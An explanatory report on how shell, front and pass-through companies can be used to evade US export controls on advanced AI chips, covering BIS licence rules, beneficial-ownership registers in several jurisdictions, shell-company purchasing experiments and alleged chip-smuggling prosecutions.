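# Shell companies and hidden ownership in the control of AI chips and cloud computing

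## What the chip controls restrict and how they identify a buyer

The United States requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. AI chips are processors, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia, that do the arithmetic involved in training and running AI models. Since November 2026, the United States has also required a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations. Many of the rules depend on facts about the customer, such as its location, owners and plans for the chips, and a company can arrange its paperwork to mislead a seller or an official about those facts.

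### A purchase through a false buyer

In a fictional example, Larkspur, an AI developer headquartered in Hangzhou, wants 512 of Nvidia's H200 chips in March 2025 but expects BIS to refuse a licence. Its founder pays an agency in Kuala Lumpur to register a new company, Tamarind. Tamarind is a **shell company** because it has no staff, no business and no premises beyond the agency's letterbox. A clerk at the agency is registered as its sole director and shareholder but holds both positions on Larkspur's behalf, which makes the clerk a **nominee**. Larkspur is Tamarind's **ultimate parent**, the company at the top of its chain of ownership. The founder, who owns Larkspur, is Tamarind's **beneficial owner**, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of who is named in its papers.

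Tamarind orders 64 servers, each with eight chips, from a manufacturer in California. It says it is a cloud provider building a data centre for Malaysian customers. Tamarind is a **front company** because it presents itself as the real buyer and user while acting for someone else. When the servers arrive, it sends them on to Hangzhou. This also makes it a **pass-through company**, which is a buyer that takes goods in its own name and forwards them to an undeclared user.

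One company fills all these roles here, but a company can fill one without the others. A Singapore wholesaler with forty employees and a real warehouse could pass the servers on without being a shell. Many shells are set up for legitimate purposes, such as holding a patent or a building. Registering Tamarind and paying a nominee may both be lawful. The export offence is moving the chips without a licence, or lying to get them moved.

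### The chips and their movements

BIS sorts controlled goods by classification number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, while related ".z" entries catch other products with such chips inside. Putting an H200 into a server therefore does not free it from control. (The newest BIS rules speak of "Super Intelligence" chips, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The hardware is the same.)

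The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 is there because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

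An H200 performs about 495 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. (Nvidia often advertises speeds double the ones used here, because it assumes that the chip can skip half the entries in a table of numbers. The legal measure excludes that shortcut.) The strictest category, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200 has more than three times that. The category also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre.

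US law covers three kinds of transaction. An *export* takes goods out of the United States, as when the Californian manufacturer ships to Malaysia. A *reexport* takes them from one foreign country to another, as when Tamarind ships to Hangzhou. An *in-country transfer* changes the user or the use without crossing a border, and would occur if Tamarind handed the servers to a Larkspur subsidiary elsewhere in Kuala Lumpur. The law also applies to many chips that have never been in the United States, because foreign factories made them with American technology. Renting out computing power was not one of the three transactions. BIS had held since 2009 that the regulations did not cover it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so remote access needed a separate control.

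### Four grounds for requiring a licence

**Destination** is the simplest ground. BIS puts countries into groups, and the most important for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts their number at more than 20, among them China, Iran and North Korea. Macau gets the same treatment in the chip rules. Controls also cover two further groups, D:1 and D:4, which BIS drew up around national security and missile technology. Malaysia was in none of these in March 2025, so the manufacturer needed no licence on account of the destination. (BIS added Malaysia and four other countries in November 2026.)

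A sale may also need a licence because of a **named party**. BIS publishes the Entity List, which gives the names, known aliases and addresses of companies, institutes and people. Each entry states which goods need a licence and how BIS will treat an application, often with a presumption that it will refuse. The requirement applies if the listed party has any part in the deal, whether as purchaser, intermediate consignee or end user. Some entries extend the requirement beyond the listed party. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, then needed a licence to supply those entities "or parties acting on their behalf", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

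A list of names is weak against new companies, because one registered last month won't be on it. BIS wrote a rule to extend certain listings to affiliates of the listed parties, but then suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless the suspension is extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

**End use** can make a licence necessary even when the country and the buyer do not. For instance, BIS restricts chips bound for certain supercomputers, for military purposes and now for data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. The seller has to find out how the machines will be used after delivery, which nobody can inspect at the time of sale.

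The fourth ground is **headquarters**. Since 17 November 2023, an advanced chip has needed a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the recipient is located. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this covers subsidiaries operating abroad (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Tamarind exists to evade this requirement. Larkspur could easily have opened an openly owned Malaysian subsidiary, but the manufacturer would have needed a licence to supply it.

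| Ground | What the seller must find out | Tamarind's papers | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Where the chips will end up | Malaysia | Hangzhou |
| Named party | Who takes part in the deal, and for whom | A new company on no list | An agent of Larkspur |
| End use | What the chips will do, and for whom | Cloud services for Malaysian firms | Training Larkspur's models |
| Headquarters | Every owner up to the top of the chain | A clerk in Kuala Lumpur | Larkspur |

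A seller can check the first row against a shipping address, but that check holds only until the goods are moved again. The last row is much harder to check, because each owner on paper may be holding the shares for someone else.

### What the seller has to know

Several of the controls, especially the end-use controls, apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. Under the regulations, knowledge includes both certainty about a fact and awareness of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning the facts. A manufacturer that notices that Tamarind is six weeks old and has a letterbox address, and decides not to ask who is paying for the 64 servers, may well have knowledge in the legal sense.

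The test under the new data-centre control is what the party knew at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This is why a convincing false customer is worth paying for. Suppose Tamarind had a website, a lease on a half-built data centre and a plausible list of Malaysian clients. An honest manufacturer would be deceived, and under a knowledge-based control it would have broken no rule by selling. A dishonest one would have respectable documents to show an investigator. The two cases look much alike from the outside, so a prosecutor has to find an email or conversation that shows what the manufacturer knew.

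The protection is limited, because where a licence requirement does not depend on knowledge, BIS can impose a civil penalty on a seller who made an honest mistake. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful. BIS has also been raising the level of care it expects. When it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS emphasised in that statement the "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for almost any item once the seller knows of a forbidden use.

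### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly, and Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test of connection speed with tests of TPP and performance density, and extended the licence requirement to more countries. It also added the headquarters requirement, and took effect on 17 November 2023.

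The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) of some AI models. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the rule's effective date as 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS staff not to enforce it.

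The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for the next eighteen months. It had moved the 2023 headquarters requirement from one section of the regulations to another, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it confirmed that the requirement remained in force for both the chips and the computers containing them (Holland & Knight, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore had therefore needed a licence throughout, even if its suppliers believed otherwise. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also contains the new data-centre control.

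### What may lawfully go to China

For most of this period a Chinese buyer had no realistic way to get a top Nvidia chip legally, because BIS reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial. The main exception was the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2023 thresholds. It needed no licence until April 2025, and the government granted licences for it that August.

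President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the far stronger H200 to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 15 January 2026, made the legal change. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now judges applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips, such as the B200 with a TPP of about 36,000, do not, so BIS still presumes that it will deny licences for them.

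The conditions limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are shipped. The recipient must verify who its own customers are, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list any remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

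The concession covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Reexports and in-country transfers of the same chips still face a presumption of denial, and so do sales to Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that routing the chips through the United States also allowed the government to collect a 25% tariff.

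Approvals far exceeded deliveries. The Commerce Department approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But on 14 July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records on 19 November 2026 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

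Beijing caused part of the delay by requiring its own import licences. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under those licences came only in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. This is hard to reconcile with the January policy, under which BIS presumes against supplying Chinese companies abroad.

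Sales then picked up, and in its third quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecast included no further sales of these products to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia itself decided to stop. BIS does not name the H200 policy among the main changes in its November rule, so the licensed route appears to remain legally open, though its main supplier no longer uses it.

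An H200 in a Hangzhou data centre therefore does not prove smuggling. It is there lawfully if it left the United States under a licence in September 2026. But if it came through Tamarind in March 2025, Tamarind reexported it without a licence, and the later change of policy does not make that legal. Even in September 2026, when Larkspur could have asked a supplier to apply for a direct licence, sending the chip through Malaysia without a licence would still have been illegal. An investigator who finds the chip needs to know when and by what route it was shipped, and whose names are on the papers at each step.

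## How company owners are hidden and what ownership registers reveal

Most names on export papers are company names. To find out whether a chip buyer is acting for someone else, a seller or investigator has to identify the people behind the company, and some businesses charge a modest fee to make this difficult. Many governments have responded by keeping registers of beneficial owners. They built most of these registers to help police trace illicit money, so firms that sell servers or rent out computing usually can't read them.

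### Agents, nominees, chains and addresses

Most people who want a shell company buy one from a **corporate service provider**, a firm that files the paperwork, pays the government fee and can also supply an address, a company secretary and nominees. Some providers are one-person businesses, some are wholesalers that manage tens of thousands of companies, and some are law or accounting firms that offer this as a secondary service. According to *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, a shell company usually costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes a few hours or days to obtain.

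Using an agent hides the customer's name from anyone who reads the public file, but not from the agent. In the fictional example of Larkspur, the Hangzhou developer that bought chips through Tamarind, a Malaysian court order might well turn up the founder's passport in the Kuala Lumpur agency's files, but only if the agency had asked for it. Some providers don't ask for identification. One told the researchers, "no information is taken, so none can be given."

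A nominee director hides who makes a company's decisions, and a nominee shareholder hides who owns it. The arrangement usually relies on private documents, such as a declaration that the nominee holds the shares for someone else, or a power of attorney that lets the real owner run the business. A seller who looks up Tamarind in the company registry sees only the clerk. Tamarind's bank may see more, because a clerk could not afford 64 AI servers and someone else has to fund the account.

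A nominee on the board is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because nominees are also common for ordinary reasons. Singapore and Malaysia both require a company to have at least one director who lives in the country, so foreign entrepreneurs who don't plan to move there often hire one.

A chain of companies makes the owner harder to trace. Larkspur's founder could have put Tamarind under a Hong Kong company, itself owned by a company in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), a British territory in the Caribbean. Malaysian records would then lead to Hong Kong, and Hong Kong records to the BVI, where another nominee might hold the shares. This works even if none of the links is secret. Police have no powers abroad, so an investigator must ask each government in turn for help, while the founder can replace a link in days. The chain is therefore most useful for hiding ownership from foreign authorities,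 and from a sales department that has a week to approve an order.

Owners can also stay off a register by dividing the shares. Many registers cover only holdings of more than 25%, so four cousins with exactly 25% each have nothing to declare under that test. A second test normally covers anyone who controls the company by other means. It should apply if one cousin gives the orders, but the authorities would first have to find that out.

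A borrowed address hides the fact that a company has no premises, and it hides where the managers really work. The company can put an agent's address on a form, but an official who visits won't find its office there. A borrowed address may also hide a connection between companies, because when thousands of firms share an address, a match with a suspicious one means little. To counter this, BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List in their own right in June 2024, so a company using one of them needs a licence whatever its name is.

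These techniques are much older than the chip controls. Findley and his co-authors cite press reports that officials searched a plane in Bangkok in December 2009 and found it was carrying North Korean arms to Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane, and there was no information on who controlled the company.

### Emails to 3,773 company agents

Cases like that come to light because something went wrong for the people involved, so they are weak evidence of how easy it is to get an untraceable company. The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by trying to buy some. Between 2010 and 2012, they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies, in 182 countries. They found the firms through web searches, since many countries don't license the trade and no complete list exists. Almost half of the firms, 1,785,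 were American.

Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential, and asked what identity documents the provider would need. The rest of the message varied, and the researchers chose at random which version each provider received, so differences in the replies can be attributed to the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, which international guidance treats as a warning sign for terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned the law, threatened penalties or offered to pay extra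 for confidentiality.

The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, partly compliant if an uncertified copy was enough, and non-compliant if the provider asked for no identification. Of the replies, 48% fell short of full compliance, including the 22% that were non-compliant.

Most emails got no reply. The researchers therefore also worked out how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer of an anonymous company. They called this the Dodgy Shopping Count:

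Dodgy Shopping Count = 1 ÷ (non-compliant replies ÷ all approaches)

Outside the United States, the count was about 12, though that sample included 63 American firms. A separate experiment covered the other 1,722 American firms. A higher count means that anonymous companies are harder to get.

The differences between countries contradicted what most governments had been saying. The count was 7.8 in rich countries belonging to the OECD, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens, so an anonymous company was about three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a rich country. In *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article using data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in OECD countries were significantly less compliant. Findley and his co-authors conclude that rich countries were unwilling to enforce the rules, since poorer ones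 managed it.

American providers did especially badly. Only 10 of the 1,722 in the separate US sample asked for certified documents. Among those that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample.

Several places that matter to the chip trade did better. Malaysia ranked just below the eight countries where the researchers never got a non-compliant reply. Hong Kong and the BVI were in the upper half of the table, and Singapore was near the middle, well above the United Kingdom. I would not rely on the exact order, because a country needed only 25 approaches to be included.

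The measure is also flawed because it counts silence as a success. American law firms rank well on it largely because 83% of them never answered. To test whether silence was a way of turning away suspicious customers, the researchers sent the silent providers a harmless follow-up asking whether they were still in business. About nine in ten ignored that too, so most of them probably just don't answer emails from strangers.

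Obvious signs of corruption made surprisingly little difference. The count was 11.5 for the baseline customer and 11.3 for the one who looked corrupt, and providers were less likely to ask the second for certified documents. The apparent terrorist financier had a harder time, with a count of 18.5. Telling providers about the international rules had no clear effect. When customers offered extra money, the share of approaches that led to a request for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, lowered the non-compliance rate among American providers from 11.1% to 7.6%. That suggests they worry more about a familiar agency with powers over them than about international standards.

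The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, set the two rounds side by side:

| Result, as a share of all approaches | 2010–2012 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identity document required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified document enough | 10.2% | 9.1% |
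| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Governments passed many new laws on company ownership between the two rounds, but anonymous companies did not become harder to buy. They may have become slightly easier to buy, but a change this small could come from the sample, because the researchers searched for providers more thoroughly in the second round and some firms had left the business. The paper also compares the first-round results with a score for how strict each country's laws were in 2010. Countries with stricter laws tended to have more compliant providers, but the score accounts for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. In the United States, the laws were much stricter than the providers' behaviour would suggest.

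### Emails to 5,000 banks

A shell company that buys servers needs a bank account to pay for them, which gives a bank the chance to notice what the agent ignored. In Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, the same researchers report on a test of that second line of defence. This time the companies were real. The team set up a dozen, in places chosen to look more or less risky: Australia and New Zealand as the baseline, Britain and the United States, the BVI and Seychelles as tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, and Pakistan for terrorist financing. (The Pakistani company was still waiting for its registration two years later, and the emails said so.)

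Research assistants then wrote under their own names to about 5,000 banks, asking to open an account and asking what documents the bank would need. They approached each bank three times, months apart, varying the company, the wording and the stated turnover ($500,000, $3 million or $30 million). A draft of the study (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021, in *Behavioral Institutionalism*) gives a response rate of 22.7%, or 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails. About 75% of the banks had also ignored a harmless test message sent beforehand.

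Risk made only a small difference to whether banks replied, offered an account or asked properly about the owner, and turnover made no difference. Banks turned away more customers when the company was Pakistani or when the email said the owner would not reveal his identity, but they did not examine the remaining risky customers more closely. The researchers think that banks follow fixed routines, in which staff accept or reject a customer and then ask everyone for the same papers. The team had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the outcome, and the scholars expected much larger effects.

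The most useful finding for the chip trade is that about a third of the replies that asked for identification did not say it had to be the owner's, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Any representative's passport would have done. Findley and colleagues point out that a bank has to verify both that a person is who they say they are and that this person owns the company. The clerk at the Kuala Lumpur agency would pass the first check with a genuine passport, and a bank that stopped there would have a complete file on Tamarind without knowing that Larkspur existed.

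### How far the experiments apply to chip buyers

The experiments show that a smuggler could easily get a company. At the 2020–2021 success rate of one approach in ten, 22 emails would give about a 90% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), assuming the providers' answers are independent of each other. Any check that depends on thousands of separate firms has this weakness, because a customer can keep asking until one firm accepts.

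These experiments can't show how many chip buyers are shells or how many shells are fronts, and no one in them tried to buy a server. A manufacturer with an order worth millions of dollars has engineers to install the machines and lawyers worried about export penalties, so it may check a customer more carefully than an agent does for a few hundred dollars. But it also stands to gain far more from the sale, and I don't think we can tell from the experiments which matters more. Banks responded similarly whatever a customer's turnover, but this is weak evidence because even the largest customer in that study was small by the standards of an AI data centre.

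In the first experiment, the researchers also stopped once a provider made an offer, so some providers might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. The test was about anonymity, which a chip smuggler may not need, because a front company with a willing local owner can hand over every document the rules require. The non-compliance rates therefore probably understate how easy it is to get a company that could be used to buy chips.

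### Recommendation 24

The rule that the providers were breaking comes from Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The 2012 version, which applied during most of this research, required countries to ensure that there was "adequate, accurate and timely information" on who owns and controls companies, and that the authorities could get it quickly. More than 180 countries have committed to FATF standards. The FATF has no power over companies or banks, but it publishes assessments of each country and can put a government on a list that makes foreign banks wary of dealing with it.

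Findley and colleagues write that the police, a government register or the provider that set up the company might hold information about its beneficial owners. They thought only the provider was realistic at the time, because they knew of just one registry, in Jersey, that recorded beneficial owners. The FATF has since moved towards registers. Under its March 2022 revision of Recommendation 24, countries must require companies to know their own beneficial owners and must have a public body hold the information, unless they have an equally effective alternative. Nominees should either disclose their status or be licensed, and accurate information is defined as information that someone has verified.

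Recommendation 24 doesn't require a public register. It is meant to give ownership information to police, tax officials and financial investigators, and possibly banks. A server manufacturer isn't a public authority, and in most countries it has no duties under money-laundering law. A country can therefore meet the standard in full without giving exporters any ownership information.

### The registers compared

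The table gives the main rules for beneficial owners. All seven systems also cover people who control a company without owning enough shares to reach the threshold.

| Place | Who files, and where | Share threshold | Who checks | Who may read it | Use to a foreign seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Only foreign companies registered in a state, with the Treasury | 25% or more; US persons exempt | Nobody routinely | Authorities; banks with the customer's consent | None |
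| Singapore | Companies, with the business registry | More than 25% | The company, which must make reasonable enquiries | Authorities | None for owners; directors and shareholders are public |
| Malaysia | Companies, with the companies commission | 20% or more | The company, which must make enquiries | Mainly authorities | Much as in Singapore |
| Hong Kong | Nobody; each company keeps its own register | More than 25% | The company, which must make reasonable enquiries | Law enforcement officers, on demand | Much as in Singapore |
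| British Virgin Islands | Companies, through their agent, with the registrar | 10% or more | The agent | Mainly authorities | Very little |
| United Kingdom | Companies, with Companies House | More than 25% | Companies House, for identity | Anyone, free of charge | Good, if the entry is true |
| European Union | Companies, with a national register | More than 25% | Varies by country | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest | Possible, on application |

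**The United States** had the most ambitious plan and has abandoned most of it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from 2024 it required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. It made the exemption permanent in a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026, according to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026). Companies formed abroad must still report if they have registered to do business in an American state, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains, but they report only their foreign owners.

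FinCEN also said it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to restore the reporting requirement and stop the deletion. They say the rule exempts 99.9% of businesses and that FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data by February 2027 (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026)). The exemption stays in force while the case proceeds, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting the data, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

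A federal appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it on the first day of its 2026 term (MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*). A later administration could therefore restore the reporting duty without a new act of Congress, though it might have to collect the data again.

For chips, the exemption matters most when the front company is American. If Larkspur's founder had set up Tamarind in Delaware, the company could have bought servers as a domestic customer and exported them itself, and it would not now have to report its owner. Even the original law would not have covered the Malaysian Tamarind, which bought from a Californian manufacturer but did not need to register in California.

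**Singapore** has required companies to keep a register of their controllers since 2017 and to lodge the details with its business registry since 2020. The public can't see these details. Anyone can buy a company profile that lists directors and shareholders, and under changes that began in 2025, the registry also discloses whether they are nominees, but not whom they act for. This is still more than a seller can learn in most places, because a seller who sees that a customer's only shareholder is a declared nominee knows to ask whom the nominee represents.

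**Malaysia** began requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to its companies commission in 2024. The clerk who holds all of Tamarind's shares would have to tell the company about Larkspur's founder, and Tamarind would have to report the founder to the commission. But the clerk is also Tamarind's only director, so the person responsible for making the enquiries has a reason to lie. Even if Tamarind reported the founder, an exporter in California would not be able to see the report.

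Since 2018, **Hong Kong** law has required each company to keep a register of its significant controllers at its own office or another address in the city, where law enforcement officers can demand to see it. There is no central filing of beneficial owners. Asking for the register alerts the company, which makes secret investigations difficult.

The **British Virgin Islands** has a 10% threshold, lower than the others, and companies have had to file ownership details with the registrar since January 2025. The local agent must by law verify its customers and can lose its licence if it doesn't, which may help explain why the tax havens did well in the experiments. Outsiders can learn little beyond the directors' names. In 2025 the government set out plans to give access to people with a legitimate interest, but it tied that interest to money laundering and terrorist financing, so a chip seller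 vetting a customer might not qualify.

In the **United Kingdom**, by contrast, anyone has been able to look up online who controls a British company since 2016. The **European Union** required its members to open their registers to the public in 2018, but its Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022 as too great an interference with privacy. A 2024 directive instead gives access to people who can show a legitimate interest. These include journalists and anyone about to do business with a company who wants to avoid a link to money laundering. An exporter might qualify on the second ground if it worded its application carefully.

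The headquarters requirement in the chip rules depends on where the ultimate parent company is based, which even a perfect register of this kind might not show, because these registers record people's names and nationalities. If a Singaporean citizen with no hidden partner owned 100% of a data-centre company, the register would be accurate, but a seller would still have to find out whether the business was really run from Shenzhen. Export law also uses different ownership thresholds from these registers, so a holding can matter for one and not the other.

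### Whether the entries are true

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of ownership registers comes from Britain, because outsiders can read the register there. Until recently Companies House, which runs it, had to accept almost anything a company filed. Findley and colleagues found a beneficial owner named Jesus Christ, listed as living in "Heaven", and another named Mr XXXXXX. The campaign group Global Witness checked the whole register in 2018 and counted about 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under the age of two.

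Absurd entries like these are probably the least harmful kind. They show that nobody was checking, but someone hiding a smuggling operation is unlikely to draw attention to it with an obviously false entry. The dangerous entries name a real adult at a real address who owns no part of the company. Counting odd names won't find these entries, and I know of no study that measures how common they are.

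In 2024, Britain gave Companies House powers to question and reject filings. Since November 2025, new directors and beneficial owners have had to prove their identity, with existing ones to follow over the next year. These changes should remove babies and joke entries from the register. They don't provide the second check that the bank researchers described, because a nominee who proves her identity has not proved that she owns the shares. Checking ownership means looking at who paid for the shares, who receives the profits and who gives instructions to the bank, and a registry with millions of companies can do that for only a few of them.

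There is no comparable evidence for Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong or the BVI. Their registers may be better than the British one, particularly where a licensed agent does the filing, but outsiders can't check.

### Privacy and cost

Opponents of the American law object first to the intrusion. The Buckeye Institute (2026), a think tank in Ohio, called it "an Orwellian federal surveillance program of small businesses" when it asked the Supreme Court to strike it down. The National Small Business Association, which brought one of the two cases, saw a threat to "federalism and individual liberty", according to Leddy's *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*. On this view, the government should not keep a file on the owner of a hairdressing business, who has done nothing suspicious, in case she later does.

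Defenders of the FinCEN database usually reply that it was never public and that owners give much the same details to their banks and the tax authorities. This answers fears about strangers better than fears about the state. A public register like Britain's lets exporters check their customers, but it also lets a stalker or kidnapper look up a wealthy family. Britain deals with this by hiding home addresses and letting people at serious risk apply for protection. The European court didn't think such safeguards were enough to justify opening a register to everyone.

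Those who object to the cost can cite FinCEN's estimate that compliance would take American small businesses more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion in the first two years, as reported in West Virginia Record's *McCuskey leads multistate coalition supporting challenge to CTA* (2025). The article gives the number of businesses as 32.6 million, which works out to a little over $900 and about four and a half hours each. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the final rule, he called it a victory for small businesses and said it did not compromise national security (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026)).

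The states that are suing reply that police and prosecutors need the database to trace stolen assets and dirty money, and that the records FinCEN plans to delete might include evidence of unsolved crimes. They don't quantify the benefit, which would be hard to do because FinCEN had been collecting reports for little more than a year when it exempted almost everyone who had to file.

A harder objection is that registers burden honest owners while criminals lie, as many will. But a false filing is itself an offence, and it can be much easier to prove than smuggling. A prosecutor who has the emails between Larkspur's founder and the clerk can show that the clerk never owned Tamarind, even if the servers have disappeared. That only helps once someone has a reason to investigate. The manufacturer had the best chance to stop the sale, but it would still have seen only the clerk's name.

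## Front buyers, pass-through companies and relabelled shipments

Since August 2025, American prosecutors have charged several groups with doing roughly what Tamarind does in the fictional example. The court papers let outsiders follow real shipments, including who placed the order, whose name went on the forms, who paid and where the chips went next. They also give some idea of what a seller, a bank or a customs officer could have noticed.

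Most of this section describes allegations. A criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn account of a suspected crime, and an indictment is a formal charge that a grand jury has approved. Neither is a finding of guilt. A guilty plea is an admission only by the person who makes it. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company have pleaded guilty, as has Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker from Taiwan. Some of the people charged alongside them deny all wrongdoing.

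### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal. Its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, allegedly used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors say that Ho, Li and a third defendant, Jing Chen, looked for customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and a second American company, which is not named in the indictment, according to Fortune (2025). The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

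Wire transfers from China totalling more than $3.89 million paid for the scheme. The chips travelled through Malaysia and Thailand, and the group allegedly hid their destination with false paperwork and fake contracts. Prosecutors describe four exports. The first two took 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips.

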